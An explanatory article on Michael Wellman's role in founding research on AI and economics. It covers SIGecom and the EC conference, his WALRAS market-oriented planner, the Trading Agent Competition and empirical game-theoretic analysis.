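# Michael Wellman and the founding of research on AI and economics

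## What is the field where AI meets economics, and who organised it?

Michael Wellman is an American computer scientist who has spent most of his career treating groups of AI programs as economies. He received his PhD from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1988 for work on reasoning and planning under uncertainty, then spent four years at a US Air Force laboratory. He joined the University of Michigan faculty in 1992 and specialises in economic decision making, according to the university's *Wellman named chair of CSE* (2020). He headed its computer science division from 2020 to 2024. He remains at Michigan as the Lynn A. Conway Collegiate Professor of Computer Science and Engineering, and his interests now include computational finance and AI safety, according to MIDAS's *Michael Wellman*, a University of Michigan profile.

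Wellman's field has never had one settled name. Its members use ideas that economists developed for people and firms to design or study software systems. The part that concerns economies whose participants are programs is sometimes called "computational economics", though economists also use that label for computer methods applied to human economies.

### The basic concepts

An *agent* is a program, person or firm that chooses actions according to its own information and goals. For example, a program might buy computing time for a laboratory. It has information on which jobs are urgent and how much money is left, and its goal is to get the jobs done cheaply. The owner of the computers runs another program, which has information on what the machines cost to run and aims to make a profit. Neither program has access to the other's information.

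A *price-taking agent* ignores its own effect on prices. If the going rate is $7 an hour, the laboratory's program works out which jobs are worth more than $7 an hour and buys time for those. This is harmless when the laboratory is one customer among thousands, but a bad assumption when it buys half of all the hours on sale, because it could then push the rate down by buying fewer hours.

A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices and choices in which each agent makes its best choice, taking the prices as given, and supply equals demand for every good. Suppose three laboratories each want one hour of computing, worth $10, $8 and $5 to them, and three owners each have one hour to sell, at costs of $3, $6 and $9. At a price of $4, all three laboratories want to buy but only one owner wants to sell. At $7, or any other price between $6 and $8, two laboratories want to buy and two owners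 want to sell, so supply equals demand. The two trades create $9 of gains, because the hours are worth $18 to the buyers and cost the sellers $9, and no other set of trades creates more. Each agent needs to know only the price and its own value or cost, which is much of why markets appeal to people who have to coordinate many programs.

One way to find the price is a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both submit offers and an auctioneer, human or software, matches compatible ones. The continuous version, which matches offers as they arrive, is common in real markets. *Agent-Based Computational Economics* (Tesfatsion 2002) gives the trading pit of the Chicago Board of Trade and the New York Stock Exchange as examples. In a continuous auction, the order of trades can affect the total gains. If the $10 laboratory deals with the $9 owner, the $8 laboratory with the $6 owner and the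 $5 laboratory with the $3 owner, there are three trades instead of two, but the gains total only $5 of the possible $9.

So far, no one has bid strategically. The laboratory with the $8 job could bid $6.50 in the hope of a better deal, but whether that helps depends on what everyone else bids. Game theory studies such situations. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two owners each choose a high or a low price. If both choose high, they earn $5 each, and if both choose low, they earn $3 each. If they differ, the owner with the low price earns $6 and the other earns $1. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose low, since an owner who then raises its price alone drops from $3 to $1. Both would earn more if both chose high, but then either could increase its earnings from $5 to $6 by undercutting the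 other.

*Mechanism design* means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested agents produce a desired result. A common example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at $10 and faces a rival bid of $7 will pay $7 whether she bids $8 or $10. If she bids less than $7, she loses the item and misses a gain of $3. If she bids more than $10, she risks paying more than the item is worth to her. Bidding her true value is her best strategy whatever the others do, so the seller can expect the item to go to whoever values it most.

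### Three groups of researchers

Economists, theoretical computer scientists and AI researchers all work with these ideas, for different purposes.

Among economists the clearest example is agent-based computational economics, which Leigh Tesfatsion of Iowa State University defines as the computational study of "economies modeled as evolving systems of autonomous interacting agents". Its aim is mainly to understand human economies. The modeller creates a starting population of buyers, sellers and perhaps government agencies, gives each one rules of behaviour and a way of learning, and then lets the simulated economy run without intervening. Tesfatsion does not allow the modeller to calculate market-clearing prices separately and impose them.

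Her survey includes results that bear on any economy of programs. Gode and Sunder ran a continuous double auction with "zero intelligence" traders, which made random offers subject only to a budget constraint and a rule that each new offer must improve on the last. The market still captured close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade, so most of its efficiency came from the auction's rules and very little from the traders' skill. At a Santa Fe Institute tournament in 1990 and 1991, thirty trading algorithms competed in a double auction, some of them with elaborate learning methods. One of the simplest won by waiting while others negotiated and stepping in when the bid and the asking price were close. In early experiments by the economist Robert Marks, simulated firms evolved their pricing strategies. In some runs they arrived at the prices that maximised their joint profit without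 explicit collusion, but in many other runs they did not.

The second group comes from theoretical computer science, and its subject is usually called algorithmic game theory. One of its starting points was *Algorithmic mechanism design* (1999), which Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen presented at the annual ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing. A textbook algorithm for sharing out tasks among machines takes each machine's running time as an input. But if the machines have different owners and only the owner knows the running time, an owner who would rather keep the machine idle can report a long time, and the algorithm will send the work elsewhere. In the journal version (2001), Nisan and Ronen argued that the designer must ensure in advance that correct behaviour serves the agents' own interests, and they worked through a scheduling problem of this sort. Researchers in this field typically prove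 worst-case guarantees, which show that a mechanism never falls short of the best outcome by more than a certain factor. Christos Papadimitriou, another leading figure, studies questions such as how hard it is for a computer to find an equilibrium.

Wellman belongs to the AI researchers, who build the agents, or the market in which the agents meet, to do a job. MICDE's *Michael Wellman*, a profile on the site of another Michigan research institute, describes his group's work as "understanding and engineering complex multiagent environments", with methods from economics as well as computer science. His best-known early idea, market-oriented programming, solves a resource allocation problem by computing the competitive equilibrium of an artificial economy. This differs from Tesfatsion's rule, under which market-clearing prices may appear only if the simulated traders happen to produce them.

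These fields overlap. Tesfatsion counts the design of agents for automated markets among the eight active areas of her own field, and the AI researchers and the theorists attended the same conference for years.

### SIGecom and its conference

That conference grew out of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, which organises much of its research activity through special interest groups. ACM's *SIG Governing Board-Executive Committee Motions* records that the executive committee overseeing these groups voted 6 to 0 during the 1999 fiscal year to charter one on electronic commerce and to appoint Stuart Feldman of IBM as chair. The group became known as SIGecom. Its creation was news to Khare (1999), whose email *Fwd* opened with "When the heck did ACM form an e-commerce SIG??" when passing on the first call for papers that March.

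The call was for the first ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce (EC), held in Denver in November 1999. Feldman was general chair, and Wellman, as programme chair, led the committee that judged the papers. Its fifteen other members included Nisan, the AI researcher Tuomas Sandholm, the Michigan economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and people from IBM, Microsoft, AT&T and Bell Labs. The organisers invited work from economics and law as well as computer science, and their nineteen suggested topics included auctions, payment protocols, privacy and "social implications".

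The organisers got the kinds of papers they had asked for. Feldman and Wellman edited the proceedings, which contain 21 papers, all listed in *1st ACM-EC 1999*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham wrote about how to get truthful bids in auctions for bundles of goods. Amy Greenwald, Jeffrey Kephart and Gerald Tesauro studied "pricebots", programs that set a seller's prices in response to those of rival sellers. Papers like these would fit easily into the field today. But in 1999 the subject was anything technical to do with buying and selling online, and the same volume had papers on shopping in virtual reality, digital tickets, software leasing, user interfaces for handheld communicators, the workload of commercial websites, and the privacy preferences of internet users.

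Accounts from the time point to Feldman as the founder. Peter Wurman, the first editor of the group's newsletter, wrote in SIGecom Exchanges' *Welcome!* (2000) that Feldman had created the group and then "coerced" him into the editorship; he also thanked Wellman for advice. MacKie-Mason writes on his own website, under *Conferences and Projects*, that he helped found the group in 1999 and the conference in 1998–99. This is his own account, but it fits his other roles: he sat on the first programme committee, was programme co-chair in 2000 and became general chair in 2007. He had also set up a research programme on the information economy at Michigan in about 1995, with faculty from several departments, so Wellman was not the only person on his campus bringing the two disciplines together.

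Wellman still held important positions. After the 1999 volume, he and Shoham edited the proceedings of the third conference, in 2001, as dblp's *ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC)* shows. In 2003 he succeeded Feldman as chair of SIGecom, heading the first slate of officers elected by the members. In *Message from the Chair*, Wellman, Menasce and Wurman (2003) thanked Feldman as "Founder", described the conference and the newsletter as the group's core services, and asked members for ideas. They also announced that the programme co-chairs for 2004, Joan Feigenbaum and Margo Seltzer, had a mandate to cover more areas of e-commerce research.

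The reason for that mandate is clear from Wellman's report on his first year, *SIGecom FY'04 Annual Report* (Wellman, 2004). The meeting in May 2004 drew 97 people, about as many as the year before. Wellman wrote that EC was already the leading venue for research where game theory and computer science meet, and that this work was "clearly the source of excitement at our gatherings". He also saw this focus as a problem, because auctions and mechanism design were "a relatively narrow slice of the field of E-Commerce" and he thought the group needed a broader scope to survive in the long run. He therefore paired a programme chair from an area of existing strength with one from an area he wanted to build up, which in 2004 were theory and computer systems. He judged that the approach had worked, and pointed to new papers on peer-to-peer commerce. The next year's chairs, Michael Kearns and Michael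 Reiter, were to continue it.

It does not seem to have changed the field's direction. The 2006 conference was held in Ann Arbor, Wellman's academic base. The first six papers in dblp's *7th ACM-EC 2006*, listed alphabetically by author, concern truthful auctions for search keywords, conditions for truthfulness, incentives for teams of agents, pricing algorithms, learning from consumers' choices, and optimal pricing with recommender systems. This is a small sample, but none of the six concerns virtual reality or middleware.

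Seven years later, in July 2013, SIGecom's advisory board, made up of former conference chairs and officers of the group, voted 15 to 10 to rename the conference. In *A Resolution on the Name of the ACM EC Conference*, Parkes, Roughgarden and Chen (2013) announced that EC would stand for Economics and Computation from 2014. They explained that the new name reflected the community's "actual breadth", insisted that papers on electronic commerce were still welcome, and committed the group to involving economists in organising the conference. They mentioned a vigorous debate but did not give the arguments of the ten who voted against.

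The conference was doing well. That year's meeting had broken its records, with more than 210 people and 221 submissions, according to Parkes (2013), in *SIGecom News*. The officers judged "breadth" by a different standard from Wellman's. In 2004 he had called game theory and mechanism design narrow compared with the whole of electronic commerce. By 2013 the officers were considering everything between economics and computer science, and the old name was too narrow for that. The subject had moved from commerce towards theory, and the vote formally recognised the change. The promise to economists held up fairly well: David Easley, Dirk Bergemann, Hervé Moulin and Larry Samuelson are among those who have since co-edited the proceedings. Commerce also remained part of the group's scope, at least on paper. SIGecom's *ACM Special Interest Group on Economics and Computation*, a later statement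 of that scope, still included a "particular focus on electronic commerce".

### Who received the credit

Wellman's main honours came from ACM as a whole and from the AI side. ACM made him a fellow in 2005 "for contributions to market-based and decentralized computation", according to the bibliographic page *Michael P. Wellman*. IFAAMAS (2012), an international foundation for research on autonomous agents, gave his 1993 article on market-oriented programming an award for influential papers. He received the Autonomous Agents Research Award in 2014. In the citation, which appears in ACM SIGAI's *Michael Wellman (2014 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024), the selection committee praised his "pioneering work that helped introduce economic paradigms in multiagent systems" and his part in launching the Trading Agent Competition, a research tournament for trading programs.

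SIGecom, the group he had once chaired, described other people's contributions in stronger terms. It gave its 2023 lifetime award to Nisan and Papadimitriou for work that "led to the creation of the field of economics and computation" (SIGecom, *Lifetime Achievement Award*). It gave the 2025 award to Éva Tardos for her analysis of equilibria and learning in games and mechanisms.

Award committees write to praise, and their judgments reflect their members' backgrounds. The members of SIGecom's lifetime award committee have been two theoretical computer scientists, Tardos and Amos Fiat, and an economist, Paul Milgrom. Their verdict fits the field that took the name "economics and computation" in 2014, where theory had long attracted the most interest. It fits research on economies of programs less well, since Wellman published his market-based planner six years before Nisan and Ronen presented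 their paper on mechanism design.

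## How did Wellman use a market of programs to solve a planning problem?

Wellman designed his 1993 planner for situations in which several programs make plans that affect one another and no central program can control them all. Suppose two shipping offices each use a program to plan their own deliveries over the same roads. If both programs choose the same cheap road, it becomes congested and both offices pay more. A central planner with all the information could prevent this, but in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, Wellman assumed that central control was not an option because the programs might be far apart, be under different authorities or come from different designers. He also wanted each program's goals and costs to stay private, so that the system could include programs that its designer did not control.

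In his solution, market-oriented programming, the programs trade with each other. The designer decides what the goods are and which programs buy and sell them, and the competitive equilibrium serves as the plan.

### Earlier markets inside computers

The idea of running a market inside a computer system predated Wellman. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992), in *Spawn*, trace it to a manual market for blocks of time on the PDP-1, an early single-user machine. In AI, the usual starting point is the contract net of the early 1980s, in which a program announces a task, other programs bid for it, and the first program picks a winner. The original bids involved no prices. Enterprise, a later scheduler, worked similarly and usually assigned a job to the machine whose bid gave the earliest finish time. Waldspurger and colleagues point out that without prices, a user could not choose a slow, cheap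 machine over a fast, expensive one.

Miller and Drexler (1988) made the boldest proposal, in *Markets and Computation*. They described "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which storage space and processor time have owners who charge for their use. Software that uses these resources passes the charge on to whoever it serves, perhaps with a royalty added, until the bill reaches the human user. Miller and Drexler argued that computer networks were becoming too varied for fixed central rules, and that prices could convey scattered knowledge about each resource's value. In a companion chapter, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) worked out how to schedule a processor by auction. Both chapters appeared in *The Ecology of Computation*, edited by the physicist Bernardo Huberman, which Wellman reviewed in 1991.

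Huberman also helped build Spawn, a working market for idle workstations, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time by sealed bids, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Waldspurger and colleagues called Spawn the first implementation of a distributed computational economy in a paper published a year before Wellman's article.

Wellman cited the contract net, Enterprise, Spawn and both of Miller and Drexler's chapters, and said the basic idea was not new to AI. He claimed that his system differed in two ways. It was explicitly built on general equilibrium theory, the economics of many connected markets, so a designer could use the theory's results to predict what a given market would do. It was also a general programming environment, whereas Spawn allocated only computer time. He modelled the name "market-oriented programming" on Yoav Shoham's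 "agent-oriented programming", and noted that three other writers had already used it for real markets in software components.

### How the system finds its prices

Wellman called the system WALRAS, after Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century French economist who first described a set of interconnected markets in equilibrium. It has two main kinds of agent. Producers turn some goods into others and choose the output that gives them the most profit at current prices. Consumers start with a stock of goods, which they can sell to buy others. Consumer i solves this problem:

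maximise uᵢ(xᵢ) subject to p · xᵢ ≤ p · eᵢ

Here eᵢ lists the amounts of each good that the consumer starts with, xᵢ lists the amounts it ends up with, p lists the prices, and uᵢ is a function that scores each possible bundle of goods. The constraint means that the consumer cannot spend more than its starting stock is worth. The prices are in equilibrium when every agent has solved its own problem and every market clears, which for each good j means:

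Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = Σᵢ eᵢⱼ

The total on the left counts a producer's output as negative consumption, so the equation requires that agents consume exactly what the economy started with plus what it produced.

WALRAS looks for such prices by trial and error:

1. It sets up one auction for each good and posts a starting price for each.
2. An agent takes one good, assumes that all other prices will stay where they are, and works out how much of that good it would buy or sell at every possible price. It sends this whole curve to the good's auction.
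3. The auction adds up the curves and finds the price at which demand equals supply. It does this by binary search: it tries a price in the middle of the range, discards the lower half if demand is too high or the upper half if supply is too high, and repeats.
4. The auction posts the new price. Agents whose other bids relied on the old price put those bids on a list for revision, and the process returns to step 2.
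5. When no agent has a bid left to revise and no price changes by more than a small tolerance, the process stops, and the final prices and quantities are the plan.

Each agent deals only with the auctions for the goods it uses and needs no information about other agents. The auctions do not coordinate with each other either. The 1993 version ran on a single processor and imitated a distributed system by calling on the agents in random order. This also helped avoid the price swings that occurred when all the agents responded to the same prices at once and overreacted together.

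This process might never stop, because clearing one market changes demand in the others. It will stop if the goods satisfy *gross substitutability*, which means that when the price of one good rises, total demand for every other good stays the same or goes up. Two similar computers usually meet this condition, because users switch to one when the other becomes more expensive. Printers and ink do not, because people who buy fewer printers also need less ink.

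Wellman took several years to establish that gross substitutability was enough for prices to converge. In the conference version, Wellman (1992) reported that he had not yet been able to analyse the price adjustments mathematically. In the 1993 article, he appealed to a recent theorem by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, and Cheng and Wellman (1998) gave a full proof in *The WALRAS Algorithm*. They treated the auctions as players in a game, each trying to minimise the imbalance in its own market. Bids can be out of date, so different agents may be responding to different prices. But under gross substitutability, higher prices elsewhere always lead an auction to raise its own price. Cheng and Wellman could therefore bound the actual prices between an upper and a lower sequence, and they showed that both sequences converge to the same equilibrium.

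They also tested what happens without the guarantee by generating random economies in which the goods ranged from substitutes to strong complements. Every economy with mild complements reached equilibrium, but few with strong complements did. Nine economies had not converged after 5,000 rounds of bidding, and others stopped at prices that were not an equilibrium. This matters for planning because tasks often need several resources together.

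### The transport example

Wellman's demonstration used a network of four locations, taken from the transportation literature. One shipper has to move 10 units of cargo from location 1 to location 4, and another has to move 10 units from 4 to 1. Both must go through location 2. From there each can send cargo straight to its destination or take a detour through location 3. The two detours share the link from 2 to 3.

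The links get congested, so the cost per unit rises with traffic. Moving x units costs x² + 20x on each of the four links that join location 2 with locations 1 and 4, and 2x² + 5x on each of the three detour links. If both shippers ignored location 3, the total cost would be 1,200.

In the simplest version of the market, shippers pay the average cost of each link they use. Let a be the number of units that each sends by the detour. The direct link then carries 10 − a units, at an average cost of 30 − a. The shared link carries 2a units, at an average cost of 4a + 5, and the last part of the detour adds 2a + 5. Shippers will move cargo to the cheaper route until the two cost the same:

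30 − a = 6a + 10

This gives a = 2.86 and a total cost of 1,143. WALRAS found this solution, but it is not the best one. In this solution, a shipper pays about 16 for a unit on the shared link, but one more unit there raises total costs by about 28 because it makes all the cargo already on the link more expensive to move. The other shipper bears part of that increase. Economists call such a cost an externality, and it leads both shippers to overuse the link.

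Wellman fixed this by adding a *carrier* for each link, a profit-seeking producer that sells transport on it. A carrier takes the price as given and expands until the last unit costs as much to move as it earns. For example, the carrier from 1 to 2 earns py − (y² + 20y) from moving y units at price p, which is highest at y = (p − 20)/2. At a price of 40 it offers 10 units, exactly what the shipper needs. Because every link now sells at its marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit, the two routes balance when:

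40 − 2a = 12a + 10

Now a = 2.14 and the total cost is 1,136, the lowest possible. WALRAS came within 10 percent of the optimal cargo movements in 36 bidding cycles and within 1 percent in 72, with each agent submitting one bid per cycle on average. The shippers pay more than before, 1,514 in total, but 378 of this is carriers' profit, which Wellman's design returns to the shippers in equal shares.

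The improvement from 1,143 to 1,136 is only 0.6 percent, since even the market with the wrong prices had saved 57 of the 64 units of cost that the detour could save. The example is more useful for showing that economic theory can be used to diagnose a fault in a system of programs and suggest a repair. The market also worked without the convergence guarantee. That guarantee assumes gross substitutability, which does not hold here because the links of a detour are complements, and a shipper has no use for one without the next.

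Each shipper still had to follow prices on every link it might use. Wellman therefore added *arbitrageurs*, middlemen that buy transport from, say, 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 and sell it as transport from 2 to 4 whenever the price difference leaves a profit. A shipper then only has to buy transport from its origin to its destination, and no agent deals with more than three goods. The arbitrageurs have to expand gradually, because if they responded fully to every opportunity, they would jump between buying nothing and buying without limit, and the market would never settle. With this restriction, the system reached the same optimum.

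### Did the problem need a market?

This problem already had a distributed solution. In 1977 the information theorist Robert Gallager published an algorithm for routing messages through a communication network, in which each part of the network calculates the marginal cost of extra traffic and shifts flow towards paths where that cost is lower. Wellman acknowledged that WALRAS with arbitrageurs behaved almost identically, and that a custom algorithm might well beat the market on any given extension of the problem. But he argued that the market would be easier to change. To include the production of goods as well as their transport, for instance, a designer could add a new type of agent instead of starting a new analysis. He described such advantages as "just speculations at this point" and said that they needed empirical tests.

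The best outside test concerned air conditioning. Huberman and Scott Clearwater had reported that a market in which 100 simulated offices traded cold air kept temperatures far more even than independent thermostats did. Ygge and Akkermans (1999), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, reproduced the result and then removed parts of the market to see which mattered. Removing the money made no difference, while removing the auction made the results about ten times better by the chosen measure, partly because that measure ignored whether the building as a whole was too hot. The original market had succeeded because every office's agent received the building's average temperature before bidding. When Ygge and Akkermans gave a conventional controller the same information, it also did about ten times better than the market.

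They then designed a market in Wellman's style, in which each office used only its own temperature and sent a demand curve to an auctioneer. They proved that this market makes exactly the same allocations as the conventional controller with building-wide data, as long as no office hits the limits of its cooling supply. The result supports Wellman's claim that prices can replace central information, but not the stronger claim that markets outperform good central control. Ygge and Akkermans warned against promoting markets for problems that established methods already handle. Their test also did not test flexibility, because all the offices were alike and none joined or left.

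### The limits of price-taking agents

WALRAS assumes that all agents are price-takers. Wellman's most serious concession was that an agent with market power, meaning one large enough to move prices, loses money by acting this way.

In Wellman's own example, one carrier controls the link to location 2, which is the only way out of location 1. A real firm in that position could charge almost anything the shipper could afford. The carrier in WALRAS charges 40 because Wellman programmed it to. This is fine when one designer writes all the agents, but Wellman used a market partly to include agents that the designer does not control.

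He suggested two ways to deal with the problem. Designers could replace the assumption of perfect competition with models of imperfect competition, including game-theoretic ones. Or they could make the market more competitive by using many small agents, letting new ones enter freely, and hiding information about the market's structure so that market power would be hard to use. Hiding information is much easier in software than in a real economy, but it would not protect against an agent that learns from experience.

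By 1997 he was describing the restriction in stronger terms. In *Market-Oriented Approaches to Multiagent Systems*, Radhakrishnan, Sandholm and Wellman compared economic theory to a cookbook that a designer can search by type of agent. It contains a recipe for an efficient outcome if agents take prices as given and certain technical conditions hold. But they wrote that when agents in a market act strategically, no protocol can both guarantee efficiency and make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others do.

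The other main limit is increasing returns to scale. Wellman's method needs the cost per unit to stay level or rise with volume, as it does on a congested road. But a full train costs less per tonne than a half-empty one. The marginal cost is then below the average cost, so a carrier that sells at marginal cost makes a loss, and a competitive equilibrium may not exist. Wellman offered no remedy within WALRAS, and replied that increasing returns make any decentralised method harder. The transport model also left out timetables and assumed a single type of cargo that could be divided into any amount.

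### What became of the method

The applications stayed small for some years. In the summary of an invited talk, Wellman (1997) reported that his group had tried the approach on "simple problems" in transport planning, engineering design and network information services. They were building more complex models and a digital library where programs would trade information services. They had also begun to study strategic behaviour, futures markets and ways of trading under uncertainty. The group kept using markets to allocate resources in the MARX project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Eggleston, Jamin and colleagues presented the project in *Survivability through Market-Based Adaptivity* as a way for computer systems to adapt without central control.

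The Energy research Center of the Netherlands applied a similar design to real equipment in PowerMatcher, which it began developing in 2004. PowerMatcher balances supply and demand among generators, heaters and other devices on an electricity network. Each device's agent sends a demand curve to an auctioneer, which finds the price at which supply equals demand and sends it back. Kok (2010), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in the Electricity Grid, from Concept towards Market Introduction*, reported field tests of increasing size and plans for commercial use. The agents are price-takers, as in WALRAS, but Kok had a better reason to assume this because the market would contain many devices of similar size.

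PowerMatcher also avoids the hardest part of Wellman's problem, balancing a chain of connected markets, because its agents bid on only one good, electricity at the current moment. One hour still affects the next, so a battery's agent has to estimate future prices from past ones. Wellman influenced PowerMatcher indirectly. In *PowerMatcher*, Kok, Warmer and Kamphuis built on market algorithms by Ygge and Akkermans, who credited Wellman and his colleagues with developing market-based allocation into a programming paradigm.

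## How do researchers study agents that respond to each other's strategies?

Treating prices as given suits PowerMatcher's many small devices, but a large buyer can gain more by considering how its purchases affect the price. Suppose one owner can supply an hour of computing for $1, another can supply a second hour for $2, and so on, and every hour sells at the price needed to bring in the last seller. One buyer values each hour at $10. If it treats prices as given, as the agents in WALRAS did, it buys ten hours at $10 each and gains nothing. If it buys only five hours, the price is $5 and it gains $25, but the total gains from trade across the market fall from $45 to $35.

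A single large buyer can find its best quantity with simple arithmetic. With two large buyers, the best quantity for each depends on how much the other buys, so they are playing a game. Economists can solve this game on paper, but in most real markets a strategy is much more complicated than a single quantity. In a series of auctions, a strategy has to specify a bid for every combination of what the bidder wants and what has happened so far. In their survey of the field, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) observe that researchers have written down complete games only for artificial cases, such as board and card games, or for highly simplified versions of real situations.

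### The Trading Agent Competition

Researchers could build trading programs and watch them compete, but each laboratory mostly tested its own programs against each other. Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues (2002) argued in *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* that results were fragile when one designer had chosen all the strategies, because how well a strategy does depends on its opponents. Firms with successful trading programs did not want to reveal how those programs worked.

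Wellman and his former student Peter Wurman organised the first Trading Agent Competition (TAC), held in Boston on 8 July 2000. In the University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots* (2000), Wellman called it "a good way to focus the research community on a common challenge". The competition attracted 18 entrants from six countries and ran on auction software from Wellman's laboratory.

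Each program played a travel agent with eight clients, who all wanted to visit the same city during the same five days. Eight programs competed in each game, so 64 clients were looking for trips. Under the 2001 rules, 28 auctions ran at once for twelve minutes and sold three kinds of goods:

- **Flights** were in unlimited supply, at prices that started between $250 and $400 and tended to rise.
- **Hotel rooms** were scarce. Each of two hotels had 16 rooms a night, which went to the 16 highest bids, and all the winners paid the lowest winning bid.
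- **Entertainment tickets** went to the programs at random at the start, and the programs then traded them with each other in continuous double auctions.

A complete trip was worth $1,000 to a client, minus $100 for each day that the arrival or departure differed from the client's preferred dates, plus bonuses for the better hotel and for entertainment. A program's score was the total value of its clients' trips minus what it spent.

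The goods were complements, which had also caused trouble for WALRAS. A client with flights but no room for one of the nights had no trip, so the missing room was worth as much as the whole trip. Several programs bid on that basis in 2000, and hotel prices rose sharply. The organisers had tried to discourage last-minute bidding by closing hotel auctions after a period of inactivity, but the programs placed tiny bids at regular intervals to keep the auctions open. In 2001 the organisers instead closed one randomly chosen hotel auction each minute, starting in the fourth minute. They also made flight prices drift upwards, so programs had to choose between buying cheap flights early and waiting to learn what hotels would cost.

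Independent teams approached these choices differently and improved on each other's work. In a preliminary round in 2001, the organisers entered a copy of the top scorer from the 2000 finals, with one line changed to suit the new rules. Twelve of the newer programs beat it. The competition became annual and added other markets. The 2010 call for entries, Trading Agent Competition's *TAC 2010* (2010), lists three games, including one about bidding for search-engine advertising.

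### Predicting prices with and without past data

The 2002 tournament also let researchers test competitive equilibrium as a way to predict prices. Programs had to choose travel dates before they knew hotel prices, so most made forecasts. For *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2011) surveyed the 19 teams and received 16 replies. They then compared the programs' opening forecasts with actual prices in the 60 games of the semifinals and finals.

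Most programs forecast the average price from earlier games. Two used machine learning: ATTac, from a team led by AT&T Research, and kavayaH, from Oracle India. Wellman's own entry, Walverine, used no past prices. It calculated the competitive equilibrium of the travel market, starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting the price p of each hotel night:

new p = old p + α × (rooms demanded at the old prices − 16)

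The price rises if demand would exceed the 16 available rooms and falls if demand would be lower, and α sets the size of the step. To estimate demand, Walverine combined the preferences of its own eight clients with the expected preferences of the other 56, which it calculated from the probabilities in the game's rules.

The study measured accuracy by the distance between predicted and actual prices, and by the average value lost per client when a program chose trips using predicted prices instead of actual ones. Walverine did better on distance and ATTac on value lost, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.16 and p = 0.18). Walverine was significantly better than all the remaining programs on both measures.

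Much of Walverine's advantage came from taking flight prices into account, which only ATTac and kavayaH also did. Cheap flights on a given day attract more travellers, who then need hotel rooms. When Wellman's group made Walverine ignore the actual flight prices, its average loss per client rose from 38.0 to 47.9. Ignoring its own clients' preferences raised the loss only to 38.6.

The result is impressive because the programs were not really price-takers. One entrant, sics, assumed that each extra room it tried to buy would raise the price by 15 or 25 percent, depending on the day. But Walverine had an advantage that no real travel agent has, because the rules specified how the game generated clients' preferences. The version of ATTac that it matched was trained on the 2001 games. The 2002 version did much worse, probably because of a software bug.

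Walverine came fifth of the eight finalists despite its good forecasts, and the winner, Cornell's WhiteBear, used historical averages for its opening forecasts. In separate trials among versions of Walverine, better forecasts clearly raised scores, but in the tournament, differences in forecast quality explained at most 12 percent of the variation in scores. The rest depended on other choices, such as when to buy and how much to bid, and on what the opponents did.

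### Building a game from simulations

A tournament ranking shows which program did best against that year's entrants. It doesn't show what would happen if the losing teams copied the winner. Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) addresses this by treating the choice of program as a move in a game. It works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a few candidate strategies, such as the programs from a tournament.
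2. A simulator runs the market many times with each combination of these strategies.
3. The analyst averages each strategy's profits in each combination and puts the results in a payoff table, called the empirical game.
4. An algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of the table.
5. The analyst searches for a new strategy that would earn more for one agent if all the others kept to the equilibrium.
6. If the search finds one, the analyst adds it to the table, simulates the new combinations and returns to step 4. If not, the equilibrium is the result.

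In an invented example, a buyer and a seller trade repeatedly, and each uses one of two programs. Program T always offers its trader's true value or cost, while program S holds out for a better price. Two T programs earn 5 each. When S meets T, S takes some of T's profit, so S earns 7 and T earns 3. Two S programs both hold out and miss some deals, so they earn 4 each. S earns more than T against either opponent, so the only equilibrium is for both sides to use S.

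Now suppose that a search finds program L, which holds out even longer and earns 4.5 against S. An agent facing S can gain 0.5 by switching to L, so the old equilibrium no longer holds. Further simulations complete the table, which shows what the program on the left earns against each opponent:

| Program | Against T | Against S | Against L |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| S | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| L | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

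The only equilibrium is now for both sides to use L and earn 3 each. An analyst who had stopped after two programs would have predicted the wrong behaviour and overestimated both sides' profits.

The most basic objection to EGTA is that an equilibrium among the strategies in the table may not be an equilibrium among all possible strategies. Adding strategies does not always bring the result steadily closer to a true equilibrium. In a four-strategy game in the survey by Wellman and colleagues, the most an agent could gain by deviating from the apparent equilibrium rises from 3 to 4 to 5 as the analyst adds the second and third strategies, and drops to zero only with the fourth. They acknowledge that there is little theoretical reassurance here, so confidence in a result usually depends on experiments.

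The cost of simulation makes it hard to include many strategies. With n players and k strategies, there are kⁿ combinations, so 8 players with 5 strategies have 5⁸ = 390,625. If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, and the count falls to:

(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!) = 12! / (8! × 4!) = 495

Even 495 combinations can be too many to simulate. One run of TAC's supply chain game, in which programs manage computer manufacturers for a simulated year, took seven hours of processor time. Running each combination just once would take 144 days on one processor. Analysts can save time by simulating only the combinations they need. To test whether all 8 players using the same strategy is an equilibrium, for example, they need only that combination and the four in which one player switches to another strategy.

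Each combination also needs many runs, because luck affects profits. Wellman and his co-authors simulated 100 random auction games and looked for equilibria using different amounts of data. With 100 runs per combination, many of the equilibria they found were false. The number of false equilibria fell steadily as they increased the runs to 1,000.

Running a simulator more times cannot correct the way it misrepresents a market. This is less of a problem when researchers are studying the simulated market itself, as they were in TAC. After the first supply chain tournament, in 2003, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and colleagues used EGTA to test whether higher storage charges would stop programs from buying far too many parts. Higher charges reduced the buying, but no reasonable charge reduced it enough. The organisers could not have learned this by rerunning the old programs unchanged, because the programs'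 designers would have adapted to the new charges.

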